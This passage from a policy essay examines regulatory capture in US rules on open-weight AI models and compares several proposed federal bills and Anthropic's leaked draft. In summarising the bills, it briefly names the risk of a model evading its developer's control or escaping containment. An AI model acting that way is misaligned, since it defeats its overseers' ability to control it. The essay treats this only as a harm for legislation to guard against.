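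Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter is harder to explain by profit. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and signing would have ended several days of attacks with no real downside. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, attributed the refusal to competition between open weights and Anthropic's business. Open weights also compete with OpenAI's and Google's businesses, and both companies signed. Amodei said he refused because he disagreed with the letter's claims about safety, which fits what he had been saying for years. A commercial explanation is still possible, since some customers and employees probably choose Anthropic for its reputation for caution.

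Before the criticism began, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also acknowledged the benefits of open models, writing on 20 July that releasing K3's weights would have "a vast range of positive effects" as well as unknown ones (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). On 28 July, Amodei and Clark signed a petition asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies eventually signed it. A slower pace could reduce Anthropic's sales or protect its lead, so self-interest doesn't clearly predict that Amodei and Clark would sign either.

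### Would three measures do the work of a ban?

Masnick argues on Techdirt (2026) that Anthropic opposes a ban but supports measures with much the same result. He grants that chip controls predate the dispute and do not target a business model, and that the proposed tests would cover Claude too. His main objection is to a crackdown on distillation. He argues that if a test can find a dangerous ability, it doesn't matter how the model acquired it, so the crackdown "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. He adds that mandatory testing could become a second barrier if it turns into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage.

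The objection about distillation applies to Amodei's second worry, that individuals will misuse a model, but not to his first, that an authoritarian government will gain a lasting military advantage. Amodei points out that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's army. Testing before release would not catch such a model, but limits on chips and copying might make it weaker. Someone who thinks this danger is remote, or who objects to American superiority as much as to Chinese, will find the crackdown unnecessary, but that is a disagreement about foreign policy rather than about Anthropic's motives.

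Techdirt also objects that Anthropic, which paid a large settlement over pirated books, is in a poor position to complain about copying. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether distillation makes Chinese military models stronger.

In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because closed labs had improved their safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Masnick was therefore right that such measures would hold back the best open models.

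A rough calculation shows how much a longer gap would matter. Suppose each new Kimi model is three months behind the best closed models when it appears. With a release every T months, its average lag is

3 + T/2

months, because the lag grows until the next release. That is six months if T is 6 and nine months if T is 12. Businesses would still have the models, but on average they would be three months further out of date. A ban would take them away from law-abiding American businesses entirely.

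Unlike a ban on business use, which criminals would ignore, a delay affects attackers as well as customers, because nobody can download a model before its training is finished. This is the strongest reply to the claim that Amodei's measures are a ban under another name. The measures probably do protect Anthropic's prices, though less than a ban would. They also leave American open developers with legally bought chips free to compete, unless officials define forbidden distillation so broadly that it covers ordinary ways of improving a model.

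Stout suggests a narrower measure than restricting open models. Labs that sell access should stop the copying themselves, because they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. Government restrictions on open models would shield these labs from the results of their own poor security. The November reports support Stout, because the labs' own safeguards delayed Z.ai. The labs may still need help against cross-border fraud.

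The Next Web found a different inconsistency. In June, Anthropic argued that restricting Fable was pointless because other models could do the same things, and its defenders said the order mainly hurt people who protect computers. In July, supporters of open weights made the same arguments about K3. Anthropic can answer that it wanted to keep selling a model it could monitor and withdraw, which is different from giving one away. It can also say that the order was a directive, whereas Anthropic had proposed a process based on independent tests. Both answers are coherent, but the argument that an ability is already available elsewhere applies to open models too. Anthropic would be more convincing if it said when it accepts that argument from a competitor.

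### The letter's own gaps

The letter's signatories deserve the same scrutiny. Besides Nvidia, they include the hardware sellers AMD, Intel and Dell; CoreWeave and DigitalOcean, which rent out hardware; and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The letter asks policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared training data and tools. Companies that sell computing would earn some of that spending. Nonprofits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI also signed, so commercial interest does not explain the whole list, but Yandle's theory would predict such a mix.

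The letter discusses cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model as attackers, but omits the hardest safety case, biology, where Amodei thinks the attacker has the advantage. It favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for small, reversible harms, but for an engineered epidemic it would mean acting after the first one. The letter acknowledges that modified weights are hard to trace or reverse, but proposes no safeguard that addresses this.

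The passage on distillation also serves the interests of several signatories. It describes distillation as a widely used technique and proposes "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. Many smaller developers use distillation to improve their models, so a broad prohibition would hurt them. Amodei quoted this part of the letter and said it described the measure he wanted. The two sides therefore agreed in principle that the law should punish some distillation, but neither said exactly where lawful copying ends, and most of the commercial stakes depend on that boundary.

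To show that it was not simply defending its sales, a signatory could have asked for something that would cost it money. For instance, Nvidia could have supported closer checks on who rents its chips abroad, and Meta could have offered to delay its own releases until outsiders had tested them. The letter contains no such offer, but Anthropic's statement does, since mandatory testing would apply to Claude.

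### What the government had done by December

By early December 2026, there was no blanket ban on open-weight models or on private use of Chinese ones. According to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the federal safety review was still voluntary and apparently did not cover open-weight models. The exclusion seems to include American open developers such as Meta and Reflection AI, which avoided the work of a review but also lost the chance to show customers that they had passed one.

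The threatened sanctions on Moonshot do not appear to have been imposed. Zhipu was already on the Entity List. The most important new restriction was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and the American labs as tightening restrictions at the same time. Chinese developers continued to release models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

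On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of their inquiry, with 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, a list of the AI components in a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but not from ordinary private business.

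Their main argument is about dependence more than misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to cheap Huawei equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The report says that Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, and that some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Dependence is a reasonable concern for future versions, but a weaker one for a model that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence, because nobody can raise the price of that copy.

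The report also describes a real attack in late September and early October, when somebody broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case supports the view that criminals can use open models effectively, but it isn't a reason to put limits on American businesses, which had nothing to do with the attack.

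The closed labs probably did not write this programme, although the chairs consulted frontier AI developers and a procurement ban would help American sellers. The chairs' first group of recommendations is to build a cheap American open-weight alternative, which would compete with Claude and GPT as directly as K3 does. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the inquiry asked whether American policy forces businesses to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, a question that a closed lab in control of the inquiry would have been unlikely to choose.

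The overall result still favoured the closed labs. Two of Amodei's three measures, both of which slow Chinese competitors, had advanced. The third, mandatory testing, was the only one that would burden Anthropic, and it had not become law. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, had already observed in July that some American measures might help OpenAI and Anthropic compete while doing little to govern what AI can do. This is evidence about who benefits, but it doesn't show that the labs caused the result, since the government had been limiting China's access to chips for its own reasons and Anthropic had campaigned for all three measures.

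Ball's prediction came partly true. Cautious companies now had reasons to avoid Chinese models that they could lawfully run: a September advisory against six Chinese companies, a congressional inquiry into three American users, and proposals to bar the models from government work.

### Which documents would settle the motives

The public record shows that Anthropic knew it would profit from a ban, because Amodei wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. It also shows that Anthropic wanted chip controls and testing before K3 existed, so K3 cannot be the original reason for those proposals. The record only suggests that OpenAI and Google signed to avoid embarrassment, and that Ball had some sympathy for the strategy he predicted. There is almost no evidence about whether Anthropic would drop its proposals if they stopped being profitable.

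Anthropic's internal forecasts would help show its motives if they compared its revenue under a ban, under chip controls and under neither. Staff messages from July about why to reject a ban would also help. They would support Amodei's account if staff wrote that a ban would not stop attackers, and Sacks's if staff wrote that courts would overturn a ban and that chip controls would hurt Moonshot more anyway. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale will be less useful, because a company has to warn investors about cheap competitors whatever its motives.

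Documents from the weekend when OpenAI signed the letter could help show its motives, as could records of any contact between its lobbyists and officials about regulatory risk around Chinese models. For Nvidia and Microsoft, drafts of the letter might show whether someone proposed a sentence on biology or chip smuggling and who removed it. The government could publish the evidence behind its charge against Moonshot, such as account records and server contracts. That evidence would establish how much copying took place, but not why anyone complained about it.

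Any of these papers would need careful reading, as the oil companies' documents did in the 1970s. It would be normal for any company that sells AI models to worry in a memo about losing customers to K3. If the memo showed that the company rejected a narrower but equally safe rule because the rule would leave K3 on sale, that would be much harder to explain innocently.

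## Tests for policymakers and rules that leave less room for rents

Legislators will probably have to vote on open-weight models before anyone outside the companies sees the forecasts and memos that could establish the companies' motives, but they can ask seven questions whose answers are mostly public. Three, about harm, narrower rules and foreign supply, help them decide whether a rule deserves to pass, while the other four help them decide how suspiciously to read it.

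### Seven questions

1. Does the rule address the stated harm? Its supporters should be able to say who might do the harm, what an open model adds to those people's abilities, and how the rule would keep it from them. But a rule can have several purposes, and a critic who tests it only against its weakest one will reject almost anything.

2. Would a narrower rule do? The best evidence is an outside expert's judgment that an alternative protects people as well, as with the telephone standards that replaced AT&T's rented box. How the sponsors respond to the alternative is also informative. The danger is a narrower rule that works only on paper. Letting developers publish any model that passes a biology test is narrower than a ban, but it is as safe only if the test finds the dangerous models.

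3. Does it bind its sponsors equally? The answer is in the definitions, the exemptions and the treatment of products already on sale. It helps to list what each sponsor would have to change on the day the rule took effect. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, as Masnick points out, so a duty that applied only to publishing weights would cost it nothing. An unequal burden can still be fair, because a closed lab can withdraw a dangerous model and an open developer can't.

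4. Did the demand precede the commercial threat? Dated documents answer this, if one picks the right threat. Anthropic asked for testing and chip controls before Kimi K3 existed, but its 2025 request to the White House came after DeepSeek's R1. An older record is more useful. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, cites statements to the Senate from 2023 in which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei supported such approval. Even an early demand may come from a company that sees competitors coming. A late one may be innocent, because a better open model is a stronger competitor and a more dangerous tool at the same time.

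5. Do people without a stake support it? In September 2026 ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote to Senate leaders together with Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and others. They wanted binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. Their letter doesn't mention open weights, so nobody can count it as support for restricting them. Common Sense Media signed too, eight months after joining OpenAI in backing a ballot measure, so it is worth checking each signatory's independence separately.

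6. Can people get the restricted product abroad? Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable Chinese models. The useful evidence is whether an attacker would get as far with one of these as with the restricted American model. But every country can argue that restriction is pointless while others sell, and if all of them do, nobody restricts anything. The United States limited CFCs in spray cans years before the worldwide agreement.

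7. Would its sponsors still back it without the competitive gain? Legislators can find out by offering a version that takes the profit away, as Congress did when it taxed windfall profits on CFCs. The version has to leave the safety unchanged. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks Amodei to support a law under which companies must publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. That would certainly remove Anthropic's gain, but it would also release models that Amodei considers dangerous, so a refusal would reveal nothing about his motives. A levy on closed labs that paid for testing open models would be a better test. Only a public commitment to specific wording should count, since a hypothetical yes costs nothing.

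These answers don't add up to a score. DuPont was late to support limits on CFCs and stood to make a large profit from them, but the limits were right.

A charge of capture can also look unfounded later if the decision had broad support. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that listeners and radio manufacturers also wanted this decision, and that there is essentially no evidence for the common view that established broadcasters were to blame.

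### Design choices and their costs

Legislators can also write a rule so that its sponsors have less to gain. The most useful choice is to base duties on what a model can do, and to judge open and closed models alike by what a malicious person could get out of them in the form the company releases. That means testing an open model without safeguards, and testing both a closed model's safeguards and the company's protection against theft.

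Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so the law needs another way to choose which models to test. Most proposals use the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. This measure is crude, and *Certified Safe* lists the possibility that it is an inadequate filter among the five main challenges for an approval system. A reasonable compromise is to use computing power to choose which models to test and base all other decisions on the results, though this still misses dangerous models that took little computing to train.

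Exempting small developers keeps fixed costs from driving them out of the market, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Ten people can retrain a large open model for a harmful purpose. Exemptions also give a growing company a reason to stay just below the threshold. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which in law usually means protection from liability for anyone who meets stated conditions. Such protection gives small developers certainty, but also less reason to look for dangers that the conditions don't mention.

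If the government pays for testing, the fee no longer favours rich companies. At the invented price of $10 million a test, 30 releases a year would cost taxpayers $300 million. Delay is a bigger problem, because a centre that can test 20 models a year but receives 30 will be a full year behind after two years. Congress could let developers release a model if the centre misses a deadline, as the 1938 drug law did with its 60-day limit, but then a dangerous model could be released untested because the centre was short of staff.

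Published standards let a newcomer know what it has to achieve and let outsiders object to requirements that only one company can meet. But developers can train a model to pass a published test, and publishing detailed questions about weapons could help people who want to cause harm. The government can publish the procedure and the pass mark and keep the questions secret, although outsiders then have to trust that the questions are fair.

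An expiry date forces sponsors to justify a rule again once there is evidence about how it worked, but it also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. By Olson's reasoning, the companies will turn up for every renewal and the public won't, so a useful rule might lapse. Congress could instead require a review by a fixed date and leave the rule in force until lawmakers vote to change it.

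Evaluators are independent only if they can report bad results without hurting their own income or careers. Those whom a lab chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but agencies struggle to match the labs' salaries, and evaluators who hope to work for a lab later have a similar reason to be lenient. Demand for external auditors is about to rise because, according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December 2026.

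Legislators could also disclose who helped to draft a bill. This costs almost nothing, but companies can avoid disclosure by suggesting ideas over the phone, and people may distrust good wording because of who wrote it. Disclosure also doesn't help groups that have no lawyers to assist with drafting. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) observes that safety proposals often assume one company controls a product and everything that happens to it after release. Open-source developers in California noticed such mistakes in recent bills and persuaded lawmakers to correct them without giving up the safety goals, but Slater warns that these developers often lack the technical and legal capacity to do this.

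### When fear of capture does the damage

Moss and Carpenter object that people long treated deregulation as the only cure for capture, even though a weakly captured law is still worth having. They write a law's net value as B − K − C, where B is its benefits, K its ordinary costs and C the loss from capture. They compare this value with η, the smallest net benefit that would justify the law.

Before a law passes, nobody knows whether capture will happen. If its probability is q, the law is worth passing when

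B − K − qC > η

Suppose η is zero and a testing law would prevent $5 billion of harm and cost $1 billion, with capture costing another $3 billion. If there is a 50% chance of capture, the law is still worth $2.5 billion on average. Even if capture is certain, the law is worth $1 billion, and a legislator who votes against it to avoid capture gives up that benefit.

Some of the remedies in their book guard against this mistake. One is to appoint devil's advocates inside an agency to argue against whatever view it is settling into. Another is to have the White House office that reviews new regulations also review an agency's failure to regulate. Both take up staff time, and people can easily ignore a devil's advocate whom they expect to object.

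### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending also need an assessment by a licensed evaluator. Anthropic's projections for the second quarter of 2026 imply revenue of about $11 billion in that quarter alone, which would put it well above the higher revenue threshold.

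The costs therefore fall mainly on incumbents, the opposite of what one would expect from a law written to keep out newcomers. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, that the bill covers only a handful of companies. But a developer has to meet both conditions, so a lab that had spent $3 billion and earned $40 million would escape the framework and the audit, however dangerous its model. A well-funded developer that gives its models away could easily be in that position.

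Another weakness of the thresholds is that the official in charge may raise them but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so a model with today's most dangerous abilities might eventually fall below the thresholds. They could then be too high, the opposite of the problem with the 40-bit encryption limit, which became outdated because it stayed too low.

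The July text doesn't ban open releases. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, and the duty to protect weights from theft applies only to "nonpublic" ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by comparison, explicitly names open-source release in its definition of deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a model already in service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, can count as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The requirement seems fair, because publication removes the developer's control. Later regulations defining a substantial modification will matter a great deal, and companies will lobby over them when few people are watching.

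The bill also has its own test of marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Under that exclusion, a developer could cite a library book but not a rival's chatbot, so developers cannot use each release to justify the next.

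Evaluators would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless they had warned of the problem. This would give them a strong reason not to be lenient, but it might also make them too cautious about open releases, for the same reason that the regulator in Carpenter's model delays approvals it can't undo.

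The most disputed part was the override of state law. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed passing an earlier, broader draft but said a similar bill with narrower limits on state laws and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The July bill limited the override to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force. Letting states go further makes regulatory capture harder, because a company has to win over several governments, but it also makes compliance more expensive, particularly for small developers.

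OpenAI's federal blueprint took the other approach. Congress would copy state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Licensing and government evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, open or closed, and would use independent private evaluators. Getting approval would take time and paperwork for every developer that needs it, and would burden newcomers most.

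An open release could still go ahead if the regulator approved it without conditions that only a closed lab can meet. Of the four texts, this one leaves the most room for rents, because its effect on competition depends on how officials use their discretion. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that licensing is a good idea, since they could profit from it.

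The SAFE AI discussion draft relies on government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet government standards. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the proposal as a minimum that state laws could exceed. The draft thus meets all three demands that ARI and its co-signatories made in September, which is some evidence that people outside the industry want roughly this. Developers would pay most of the compliance costs, and taxpayers would pay for the evaluators.

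Liability might stop a developer from releasing an open model even if the model met the standards. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of an open model can't watch for such actions, so its legal risk depends heavily on whether its liability ends when someone else retrains the model.

The draft would also let the government's testing centre, CAISI, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a limit can protect whoever is ahead. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability, a rival scores 80, and each may improve by at most 10% a year. If both improve by the full 10%, they will score 110 and 88 after a year, and the gap will have grown from 20 to 22. A limit on the level of capability, rather than on its growth, would let the rival catch up while still holding back the most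 dangerous models.

Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If open models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, the abilities of today's best closed models will be freely available well before then. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but it can't be used to retrieve weights that are already published.

### Anthropic's draft

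On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

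Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and the department could never set its own standards. Hashim says the draft's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment are better than FRONTIER's.

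Nothing in these terms singles out open weights, and the high bar for blocking would protect Moonshot's American equivalents as much as Claude. This should surprise critics who expected Anthropic to write a law against open models. The draft looks more like an attempt at corrosive capture than an attempt to create an entry barrier. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself after the government had targeted it, which is plausible given the June export order. But even if Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary officials, the rule it proposed could still be too weak.

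The weakness is greatest for open releases, because a court order that takes a month can still prevent most of the harm from a closed model but would come too late for an open one.

Anthropic told Politico that the leaked draft bill represented proposals it had advocated since June. But in June it had publicly proposed that the government be able to block models that failed independent tests, and the draft made that far harder. Without the leak, few people could have compared the two. The company has promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

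| | Evaluators | Power to block a model | Stronger state laws | Who bears the cost | An open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private bodies | Government | Remain, in the revised version | Mainly the largest developers | Lawful; may need a new risk assessment under the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Independent private bodies | Government, by refusing approval | Remain | All who need approval, newcomers most | Needs approval |
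| SAFE AI draft | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Remain | Developers and taxpayers | Must meet federal standards; liability may deter it |
| Anthropic's draft | Private bodies that labs may pay | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Overridden | Developers pay for evaluations; the public bears more risk | As hard to block as a closed model, but impossible to recall |

Chinese developers could ignore all four, so strict rules could leave American open developers with costs that their closest competitors avoid.

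### Who should run the system?

*Certified Safe* would give the job to a public regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After the experiments, the regulator would set conditions for release and for safety measures afterwards. A developer of open-weight models could pass the experiments but might be unable to meet these conditions.

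The proposal cites a figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, which leaves out the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 on Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by two foreign airlines. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. A regulator that depends on a company's expertise can end up trusting it too much. Requiring approval also favours companies the regulator already knows, even if nobody has captured the regulator.

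Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body that would oversee companies including his own. Engineers who build the models could probably write better tests than officials, and revise them faster. But of these arrangements, a body run by its leading members is the most exposed to capture that keeps rivals out, because competitors would write each other's rules. The FCC made a similar mistake when it let AT&T write the tariff that required the rented box. Seats for open developers and outside researchers would help, as would a public agency with the power to reject a standard.

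Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance, the government would authorise competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. With several certifiers, no single company could easily control the standards. The greater danger is leniency, because developers would shop for the easiest certifier unless the government withdrew authorisation from lax ones. The protection from lawsuits could be especially valuable to open developers, who can't supervise their users, but only if certifiers were willing to approve open releases.

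Ball was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, when he wrote the proposal. He then worked in the White House and now works for OpenAI, which would benefit from the protection he proposed. His job at OpenAI can't explain a proposal he made before he joined the company, but it is a good reason to look closely at any later version.
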